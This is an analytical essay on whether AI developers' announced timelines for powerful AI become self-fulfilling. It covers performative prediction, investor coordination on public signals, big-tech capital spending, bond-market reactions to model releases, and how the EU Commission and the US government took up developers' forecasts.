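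This reaction jumps at five years, so the 1954 result does not apply to it. It has two fixed points, but a reaction with a jump may have none. For example, a government might restrict the training of large models if it expects the system within five years, so that T is 9 if A is at most 5, and 3 otherwise. Every announcement is then wrong, because an early date leads to a late arrival and a late date leads to an early one.

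The physicist John Barrow made a related objection to Simon in a 1998 letter, arguing that the theorem Simon used "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices." The objection fits a single government making a yes-or-no decision. It seems weaker for thousands of investors with different thresholds, because their total spending would change almost smoothly as the announced date moved. But smoothness may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

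### Performative prediction

Computer scientists returned to the problem because organisations now use machine-learning models to make predictions about people, who then respond. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank's new data then differ from the data it used to build the model, and the usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a two-step cycle in which someone fits a model to the data and using the model then shifts the data.

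Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result once people have reacted to that model. A loss function measures how bad the model's predictions are. They then define two things a forecaster might want:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model produced.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

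A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that an organisation that retrains it on the new data gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data shift when the model's settings change, γ measures the upward curvature of the loss around the best settings, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. If the condition holds, retraining approaches a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If it fails, retraining may go on for ever. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast alternates between two values, as it does with the government restriction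 above.

In the linear timeline examples, γ and β are equal if the loss is the squared error in years. The condition is then that the feedback strength lies between −1 and 1. This is why the corrections settled with strengths of 0.6 and −0.5 but not with −1.5.

A stable prediction need not be the best one, even if accuracy is all that matters. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, suppose that announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2p. An announcement of 75 percent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. But announcing 83 percent gives a slightly lower average squared error, about 0.183 instead of 0.188, although heads then comes up only about 77 percent of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to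 predict.

A forecaster can reduce its errors by learning more about the world as it is, or by moving the world towards a state that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For a developer, steering might mean announcing a date that commits investors so firmly that little uncertainty remains.

The two kinds of model were close in the coin example. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they must be close when people react only weakly and the loss function is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stressed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two models can be far apart in general.

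*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme case. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and very slightly more will be right on average, since the event happens half the time. These forecasts are about as uninformative as possible, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster had announced zero, the event would have happened only one percent of the time and the error would have been 0.01. Perdomo adds that observers of a forecaster who passes such tests of accuracy might believe that the forecasts had no influence on the data.

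The timeline examples leave out chance, so any forecast that comes exactly true has no error and is both stable and optimal. In the data-centre example, this applies to both the 3-year and the 9-year forecast. They are equally accurate, so anyone choosing between them needs another criterion, such as how long society has to prepare.

Accuracy can also conflict with what a forecaster wants to achieve. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. A developer that announced an early date to get governments to slow the work down would likewise hope to be wrong.

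### Why a developer cannot simply calculate the right date

To find the fixed point, where the forecast stays correct after people react to it, a developer has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera points out. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the main difficulties of public prediction are those of private prediction is therefore too optimistic for AI timelines.

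In the first linear example, 5 years was correct because people fully believed the announcement. Suppose instead that they weight it equally with their earlier expectation of 8 years. The reaction becomes T = 4.4 + 0.3A, and the correct announcement is about 6.3 years. A developer that still announced 5 years would be wrong by 0.9 years, even if it had judged the technology correctly.

Past announcements are unlikely to show how people react to a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers can sometimes separate a prediction's effect from its causes, for example if the forecaster chose predictions partly at random. This separation is not guaranteed if the prediction follows smoothly from the evidence. AI developers presumably base their dates on their research results, and they are unlikely to announce random dates as an experiment.

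Forecasters don't need to know in advance how people will react to a forecast if they get enough attempts. Perdomo proved that they can always find predictions that are right on average by predicting repeatedly and observing the results, even when a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the reaction. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attempts. This could work for a bank with thousands of borrowers, but developers can observe the arrival of the first automated AI researcher only once. Smaller milestones, such as OpenAI's research intern, give them a few more attempts, though probably not under the same conditions. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same predictive model always produces the same distribution of data, but investors who have seen a company miss one date may react differently to the next.

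The examples so far also have only one announcer. Morgenstern already recognised that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from several competing ones. Suppose two developers' announcements contribute equally to the feedback in the first example, so that T = 2 + 0.3A + 0.3B, where B is the rival's announcement. The first developer should announce about 4.1 years if the rival announces 3, and about 6.3 if the rival announces 8. Neither can work out its own correct forecast without knowing what the other will announce.

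In this example, competition makes each developer's announcement less influential, but the two together have as much influence as the single developer did. If both move their announced dates one year earlier, the system still arrives 0.6 years sooner. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a more reassuring result about "performative power", a measure of how much a firm can steer the people who use its service. In a simple market model, two firms with interchangeable services have no performative power, because users can switch. That result probably doesn't apply to timelines, since an investor can listen to every developer at once and may find an early date more convincing when several announce it.

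Finally, the equation requires an event that everyone can date, and "powerful AI" is too imprecise for that. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Asking about the same definition in different ways could move the answers by another ten to fifteen years. Anthropic's definition requires a system to match Nobel Prize winners in "most" disciplines, and people may disagree about when that has happened. If a lenient reader dates it to 3.8 years after the announcement and a strict reader to 5.8, the first will judge a forecast of 3 years fairly good, the second will judge it badly wrong, and they will calculate different feedback strengths.

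A developer could avoid some of these problems by publishing a conditional forecast instead of a date. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment or policy choices. In the data-centre example, the developer could say the system will take three years if investors pay for the data centres and nine if they do not. Investors might still react to the forecast, but it would be correct whatever they decided.

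## How announced timelines affect investment

An announced date can speed up an AI system's development through investment only if investors or executives spend more, or spend sooner, because of the date. The money must then buy compute that developers would not otherwise have had, and that compute must help produce the capability. Researchers have estimated how compute affects capability, but they know much less about how announced dates affect spending.

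### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente argued that companies and governments come to feel bound to develop a technology that does not exist yet because people convert promises about it into requirements. Suppose engineers tell their managers that a new material could replace an old one. The managers put the material into the company's research plan and give the engineers a budget. The engineers then have to report progress, and rivals who hear of the plan have to decide whether to match it. Anyone who falls behind must explain why. Developing the material has become an obligation, possibly without anyone learning anything new about whether it works.

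Van Lente studied this process at three scales. In a research project at the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. In membrane technology, a whole community formed around something that might one day exist. The largest case was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente later used the idea in the subtitle of a chapter, *Forceful Futures: From Promise to Requirement* (2000).

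The French sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly describes a similar sequence, in which several options narrow to one promise, which then comes to seem necessary. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, he writes that a promise attracts more support if it answers a problem that people already think urgent and if specialists in the field back it. Promoters often add that latecomers will have no place in the new industry. Options that get no early funding tend to die out, so the promised technology later looks like the only one that was possible. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that a promise coordinates the expectations of the many people who have to contribute.

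In October 2025, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki presented their dates for automated research together with a compute plan of about $1.4 trillion. Anyone who accepts the dates can work out roughly when the chips have to arrive. Altman also wanted an "AI factory" that could add a gigawatt of compute every week, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. But he made that expansion depend on growing revenue and growing confidence in the models, so the dates alone did not commit OpenAI to it.

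By July 2026, Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, a model due in June, and Sophia and Cai reported for Reuters that investors were increasingly uneasy. On an earnings call that month, analysts asked why the model had slipped and whether Google had ceded the lead to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned spending for 2026 again at the same time. This looks like an example of van Lente's requirement, but the date was for a product, and the analysts were comparing Google with rivals that had already released theirs, not holding it to a forecast of AGI.

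### Why a public date gets extra weight

Investors in AI often have to guess what other investors will do. A fund that backs a start-up needs someone else to pay for the next round, and a company that builds a power station for data centres needs someone else to build the data centres. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that people in this position have good reason to give a public statement more weight than private information of the same quality.

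Their model builds on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Each person in the model wants to be close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does. The best action is

action = (1 − r) × expected truth + r × expected average action.

Here r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the coordination motive. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both contain random errors. Morris and Shin write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of the private one, where a higher precision means smaller errors. Once everyone has allowed for everyone else's behaviour, the weight on the public signal is

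α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the public and private signals are equally precise and investors have no motive to coordinate, the public signal gets half the weight. With a coordination motive of 0.5, it gets 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Both signals help an investor estimate the truth, but the public signal also shows what other investors have seen. An investor who wants to coordinate with them has a further reason to rely on it, because they will rely on it too.

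Suppose a developer announces that a system is 3 years away, while an investor's own equally reliable research points to 9 years. An investor who wanted only to be right would plan for 6 years, while one with a coordination motive of 0.5 would plan for 5.

Errors in the announcement also do more damage than errors in private research, because private errors tend to cancel out across many investors, while all of them share the announcement's error. If the announced date is a year too early, investors will on average act eight months too early, instead of the six months that would result if they weighted the announcement and their own research equally. Better private research does not fully protect them, since they give the two equal weight even when their own research is twice as precise as the announcement.

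People in a laboratory experiment reacted less strongly to shared information than predicted. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) discusses an experiment in which pairs of people each saw one private and one shared signal about an unknown number. They earned more for choosing a figure close to that number and to their partner's choice. With a coordination motive of 0.5, they gave the shared signal about 56 percent of the weight, compared with a predicted 67 percent. With a motive of 0.75, they gave it 66 percent, compared with a predicted 80 percent.

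Cornand and Heinemann attribute the gap to how far people reason about one another. Most participants seemed to realise that their partner had seen the shared signal, but not that their partner would take into account that they had seen it too. In the example above, a weight of 56 percent would lead the investor to plan for about 5.6 years. Professional investors may reason further than the participants did, but nobody has measured the coordination motive among AI investors.

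Morris and Shin also assume that the public signal is noisy but unbiased. A developer that needs money has a reason to name an early date, and investors who know this can discount it. Even then, the date may still be a common reference point. If investors all add two years to whatever date OpenAI announces, their estimates will still shift together when OpenAI changes the date.

The truth in the model also stays fixed whatever people do, whereas funding for data centres can change the date an AI system arrives. The result therefore helps to explain uptake, but not whether the investors' response makes the announcement more accurate. It also applies to other public information, such as a released AI model, a test score or a quarterly report, which can coordinate investors in the same way.

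### What the buyers of compute say

Most of the money for AI data centres comes from a few large companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, their plans for the year totalled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These totals include some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

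In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might be overbuilding by the following year. Alphabet had just spent $13 billion in a quarter, almost double what it spent a year earlier, the NZ Herald reported. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Sherwood News.

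Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be riskier to build for superintelligence in five years if it turned out to be possible in three. This is fairly good evidence that expected dates affect spending decisions. It is weaker evidence that announcements do, because Zuckerberg employs his own researchers and does not have to rely on dates from OpenAI or Anthropic.

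The belief that underbuilding is worse than overbuilding could make announcements either more influential or irrelevant. If building too little would cost a company nine times as much as building too much, it should build whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will need the capacity. A date that the speaker calls merely "plausible" could be enough to persuade it. However, a company that needs so little persuading has probably already decided to build after trying the existing models and watching its rivals order chips, in which case the announcement would make no difference.

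Revenue is another possible reason for the spending. Pichai (2026) reported in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year, which he attributed to strong demand for AI. Such demand would probably make an executive want more data centres even without any expectation of AGI. Growth of this kind cannot explain the decisions of 2024, when Alphabet was already doubling its spending and analysts were asking where the returns would come from. Expected revenue could explain those decisions, but that expectation might have come from the success of ChatGPT and similar products rather than from announced AGI timelines.

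Investors are also selective about what they finance. Gerut (2026) wrote in Fortune in February that they had rewarded AI spending with record valuations when they thought it was justified, and punished companies when they doubted the returns. This suggests that investors weigh a developer's announced date against evidence about sales.

Better data could help show whether revenue or announced dates drive the spending. If revenue does, spending should follow customers' orders and go largely into running existing products. If announced dates do, spending should rise when developers announce earlier dates, even without new orders or a better model, and more of it should go into training future systems. Companies seldom publish figures detailed enough to check this.

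Announced timelines probably affect investment least at companies like Alphabet, which can pay for much of their AI work from advertising. They probably matter more to developers that must raise outside money years before they expect to earn it back. These developers have to tell investors what they expect to have built by the time the investors want a return, which requires a date. But Alphabet and its peers also rent compute to developers. If an announcement persuades investors to fund a developer, the developer could later spend some of that money on compute from these companies, so revenue and announced timelines are not entirely separate explanations for investment.

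### How financial markets have reacted

Bond markets may give some idea of whether investors believe AI will soon transform the economy. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that such a belief should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be killed by AI, have less reason to save now, and when people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, since people who are unsure how they will fare may save more as a precaution. The economists found that real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

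If this is right, widespread belief in an early date would partly offset its own self-fulfilling effect by making borrowing more expensive for everyone, including the companies that build data centres.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such effects around the release of new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They used US government bonds because bond payments do not depend on AI companies' profits, whereas a rise in Alphabet's share price might mean only that investors expect Alphabet to earn more.

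Bond yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current price, fell around the releases instead of rising. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It began before the release, perhaps because outside experts had tried some of the models early. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether falls this large could easily occur by chance, and whether a few releases or other economic news explained them. The pattern mostly remained after these checks, although it was not always statistically significant.

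They also classified each release as good or bad news about the pace of progress, counting it as good if the typical AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction website, moved earlier around that date. Yields fell mostly around the good news. Of the available market evidence, this comes closest to showing a reaction to timelines, but the new models' performance may have moved both the forecasts and the yields.

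It is unclear what the investors were thinking. In a simple economic model, their reaction to the average release would mean that they lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both would be odd reactions to faster progress, so Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who save a large share of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Or it may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer, an idea associated with the economist Howard Kung, who worked with James Paron on *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post about the same puzzle.

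A newer study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), makes the reaction harder to interpret. It extended the sample to 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone could download and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed models, as before, but rose by about as much around open ones. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect. The change in yields also did not differ meaningfully by whether forecasters expected AGI sooner or later after a release.

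Björkegren points out another problem with the original result. The estimated effects of the 2023 and 2024 releases add up to a 1.5 percentage point drop in long-term yields, which then averaged about 4.25 percent. That seems large for a set of product launches. With open models included, the total is much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. His results suggest that investors may care as much about who will profit from AI, or how it will spread, as about how soon it will arrive. He cautions that the sample is small and that release dates might coincide with other events that move markets.

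Even if the falls in yields are real, they would do little to speed up AI directly. A developer that borrowed $10 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save $10 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre. Share prices and private funding matter more, and these studies were not designed to measure them.

Neither study tests what happens when a developer announces a timeline. Investors can try a new model themselves, but a timeline gives them only the developer's opinion and perhaps a hint of what it has seen in its lab. Their reaction to a release is therefore poor evidence of how they would react to a timeline. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases because they wanted news about capabilities, and they accept that such news also arrives at other times.

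A direct test would need days on which a developer announced a new date and little else. OpenAI's livestream would be a bad choice, since the company announced its compute plans at the same event and a new corporate structure in the same week. It also had no publicly traded shares at the time, so a researcher would have to look at its suppliers' shares. A rise in their price could reflect the promised chip orders, and it would be very hard to tell how much of it came from the March 2028 date.

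### How many months could the money save?

Extra compute seems to bring capabilities forward. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated what would happen to capabilities if compute growth slowed. They measured capability by "time horizon", a figure published by the evaluation organisation METR. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute developers used also grew at a steady rate.

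In their model, capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers use some of their compute to train models and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. More compute therefore helps twice. Whitfill and his co-authors conclude that

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

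Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family use much the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, and one shared slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence, but the relationship held over about four orders of magnitude.

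They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the old trend, this slowdown would delay the point at which AI systems complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. The delays are so long because slower growth pushes back distant milestones more than near ones.

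These estimates concern a slowdown in compute, whatever causes it, so using them for announcements requires a guess about how much compute the announcements bring in. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than developers have today. Hardware grows 4 times a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 10 times a year and developers reach the milestone in 3 years. Now suppose that hardware would have grown only 3 times a year if nobody had announced any dates. Effective compute would then grow 7.5 times a year, and the milestone would take

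log(1,000) / log(7.5) ≈ 3.43 years.

The announcements would have saved about five months. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented. The milestone is 3 years away in each case unless the extra money arrives late.

| What the announcements do | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Raise hardware growth from 3.8 to 4 times a year | Less than 1 month |
| Provide a third more compute once, without changing its growth | 1.5 months |
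| Raise hardware growth from 3 to 4 times a year, but only after the first year | 3.6 months |
| Raise hardware growth from 3 to 4 times a year | 5 months |
| Raise hardware growth from 3 to 4 times a year, with algorithms speeding up in proportion | 9 months |
| Raise hardware growth from 2 to 4 times a year | 15 months |

The nine-month figure depends on an assumption, taken from Whitfill and colleagues, that faster growth in compute also speeds up the search for better algorithms. That assumption may fail if AI systems begin to do most of the research and can improve algorithms without many more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility, which they call a software-only singularity. If it happened, money would matter mainly by affecting how soon it began.

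Even a gain of five months would require announcements to have a very large effect on investment. After three years, hardware would have grown 64-fold with the announcements and 27-fold without them, so the announcements would account for more than half of all the compute in use. This seems too much, given how many other reasons buyers have to invest. If announcements raised hardware growth only from 3.5-fold to 4-fold a year, they would save about two months and still account for about a third of the compute after three years.

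Investment also takes time to produce working computers. OpenAI announced its goal of building an AI research intern eleven months before the intended date, and companies usually need longer than that to plan and build a large data centre. New investment could therefore have done little for that goal, though it could do more for one several years away. If chip factories and power companies are already working at full capacity, more money may first raise prices. One developer may also get its chips sooner only because another gets them later, which would change who reaches the milestone first without much changing when it is reached.

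Feedback strength is another way to express the result. If the announcements made investors expect the system two years earlier than they would have without them, and this saved five months, the feedback strength would be about 0.2. If it saved two months, the strength would be less than 0.1. With feedback this weak, developers could not make a badly mistaken forecast come true just by using it to raise money.

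It therefore seems reasonable to guess that announced dates shift a milestone about three years away by a few months through their effect on investment. There is a real possibility that the effect is close to zero. The broader promise of AGI could have a much larger effect. People founded and funded companies such as OpenAI because they thought AGI was possible, and without that belief the industry might be years behind. But most of that effect would remain if developers kept promising AGI without giving dates.

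### When the money comes and the capability does not

A promised technology can attract heavy investment and still not be delivered. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that developers keep investment flowing by continually claiming that AGI is near. It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s. The government spent a billion dollars on the programme because officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, but it did not meet its goals.

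In this example, people believed the promise and paid for it but did not get what it described, so belief and funding are not enough to make a prediction come true. The example is weaker evidence about today's developers, who can measure how their models improve with more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues did, and whose investors can use each new model before paying for the next. The programme's managers had no comparable record. Still, a steady trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete does not guarantee a system that can set its own research questions, so investment might produce the measured progress without the announced capability.

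When a technology disappoints, its promoters tend to blame too little money, too much regulation or a society that was not ready, according to *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), a blog post on technological promises. A missed date can therefore become an argument for more spending. Joly makes a related criticism of the "hype cycle", a popular diagram from the consultancy Gartner in which every new technology passes through inflated expectations and disappointment before it matures. He argues that treating disappointment as a natural stage means nobody has to answer for the promise that led to it.

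A failure may do more damage when the promise was specific. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters of a vague technology can rename it or change direction after a disappointment, while promoters of a narrowly defined one find it harder to recover. OpenAI left itself less room to adjust when it named a month for its automated researcher, although Altman kept a little by saying "We may totally fail at this goal."

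Investment that follows a promise can also leave less money for other research. Joly gives the example of agriculture, where investment in genetically modified crops left little room for ecological methods that might have brought wide benefits. If the current approach to AI turned out to need an idea from a neglected field, announcements that drew nearly all the money and researchers into scaling could delay the system they described. There is little sign of this so far, since the current approach is still producing rapid progress, but it could happen even if a developer is confident in a date.

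Disappointment can spread beyond the project that failed. Joly recounts that after gene therapy fell short of expectations, researchers and the American drug regulator began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Investors in AI might similarly respond to one developer's missed date by investing less in all of them. In the example above, if this slowed hardware growth from fourfold to threefold a year, a milestone three years away would arrive five months late.

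## How governments take up developers' timelines

Governments can speed up or delay an AI system in ways that investors cannot. They decide how quickly a company may build a data centre or connect it to the grid, which chips it may sell abroad and, if they choose, whether it may train a new model. Officials seldom say where their expectations about AI come from, so it is usually hard to tell whether a developer's announcement influenced a policy. One statement by the president of the European Commission is an exception, because campaigners obtained the sources behind it.

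### The European Commission's forecast

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed world leaders and technology executives at an AI summit in Paris. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* begins with the rapid succession of new models. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said, without naming anyone.

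Three months later she presented this expectation, which she had earlier attributed to "some", as the Commission's own. On 20 May, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Anthropic's wording changed in a similar way, from "could" to "we expect" on its website.

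Part of the change from 2050 to 2026 may come from comparing two different milestones. Von der Leyen did not say where the 2050 date came from, but it is close to the median of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND study cites. Those researchers were forecasting machines that outperform people at every task, and a system could approach human reasoning long before it could do that.

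The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request for the evidence. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and the quotations it had used. These were statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Amodei and Altman were raising money to build such systems, and Huang's company sells the chips that run them.

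On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's main paragraphs. The scientists described the executives' words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and objected that she had repeated them without independent verification, in the middle of a speculative bubble. A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. Shrishak, a fellow at the ICCL, and Birhane had both signed the letter.

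A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as adding, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." The denial is hard to reconcile with "we expect", which normally introduces a forecast. The remark about planning does fit von der Leyen's use of the forecast fairly well, since she wanted a budget that could adapt to surprises, and her next example was storms, floods and heatwaves.

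### What the statement changed in Europe

In the budget speech, von der Leyen complained that the EU commits 90 percent of its money in advance and keeps less than 4 percent in flexible reserves. AI was one of her reasons for wanting more flexibility in the budget. She also mentioned the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an earthquake in Croatia and floods in Italy. Those events had already forced the Commission to improvise, so her argument would have been about as strong without AI.

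In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which its president called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews (2025) traced the proposal to the experience of von der Leyen's first term. The budget includes a competitiveness fund worth over €400 billion, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*. The fund would support AI alongside space, biotechnology, clean technology and defence. Even before the speech, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had called for an extra €800 billion of public and private investment a year to address Europe's relative decline, according to the AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment*.

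Even if the statement helped to secure some of this money, the money comes too late to make the forecast true. Von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but the new budget starts in 2028, and governments were still negotiating it in October 2026. At most, the money could bring forward some later milestone.

The Commission had announced its largest AI programmes before the budget speech. In Paris, von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion. She also announced "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Since she mentioned the one-year forecast in the same speech, developers' timelines may have had some influence on these programmes. But the reasons she gave were competitiveness, security and public health, and she wanted Europe to focus on using AI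 in its existing industries, which would be worthwhile even if human-level AI were decades away.

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is the best candidate for a policy that rests on developers' expectations. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's statement that the next frontier models were "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence." That belief would be a good reason to build gigafactories, because these centres for training very large models make little sense unless such models are worth training. However, the statement gives no date, and the Commission had already announced the gigafactories two months earlier.

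The gigafactories are also small by American companies' standards. The Commission hopes to raise €20 billion for them, roughly a twentieth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects in 2025. Companies have proposed projects worth €230 billion, so the total could grow, but Europe would have to build most of those projects before they could affect any developer's timeline.

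Some critics think the main effect has been on regulation. In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (2026), the German law professor Hannah Ruschemeier describes "epistemic capture", in which the companies that produce much of the research on AI come to shape what regulators know about it. Her main example is the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package in which the European Commission proposed letting developers train AI on sensitive personal data under certain conditions, and postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until the end of 2027 or, for some systems, 2028.

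Looser rules could speed up development a little. But the postponement also happened because the private bodies responsible for the technical standards had missed their August deadline. Ruschemeier accepts that geopolitics, new political majorities and the economy pushed the Commission in the same direction. She puts most of the blame on the belief that regulation holds back innovation, which does not depend on AGI arriving by any particular date.

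The European case meets the uptake condition unusually clearly, because the Commission itself identified the announcements it had relied on, but the evidence for direction and dependence is poor. Shrishak and Birhane list several costs of AI hype, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI project, but an organisation might pay for such a tool simply because today's models are useful. They do not identify a budget line or a rule that exists because von der Leyen expected human-like reasoning in 2026.

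### Anthropic's advice and the American plan

In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic asked the government for particular policies and got several of them, but no disclosure shows what officials thought of Anthropic's announced timeline.

Anthropic's wording changed from "could" to the firmer "we expect" in its web summary of March 2025, but later became vaguer. The submission's other deadline, "during this Administration", was already looser, since the administration ends in January 2029. When Anthropic commented on the government's finished plan in July 2025, it wrote only that such systems would arrive "in the coming years". The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives no date for powerful AI in its chapters on innovation and infrastructure, and those chapters also omit the 50-gigawatt target that Anthropic had proposed.

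The table compares the main requests that Anthropic (2025) made in March with the government's policy in July.

| Anthropic's request | Government policy by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, with faster permits and use of federal land | Faster permits and use of federal land, without the target |
| Federal testing of AI models for national security risks | More testing, led by the successor to the AI Safety Institute |
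| Tighter export controls, including on Nvidia's H20 chip | Support for export controls in general, but a reversal on restricting the H20 |
| AI tools wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Access for all federal employees whose work could benefit |
| Sharing of intelligence about threats to AI developers | A new centre for sharing AI security threats, and cooperation with developers on protecting their technology |
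| Better data on AI's economic effects | Studies by the statistical agencies and a new research hub |

Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its own. Officials may have followed Anthropic's advice, but they may well have agreed with it already. In its submission, Anthropic praised the administration for making energy supply a "Day 1 priority", and by July President Trump had already reformed environmental reviews and set up a National Energy Dominance Council. Other companies also had reason to make the same requests, since faster permits help everyone who builds data centres. Anthropic may even have chosen its requests to suit the administration.

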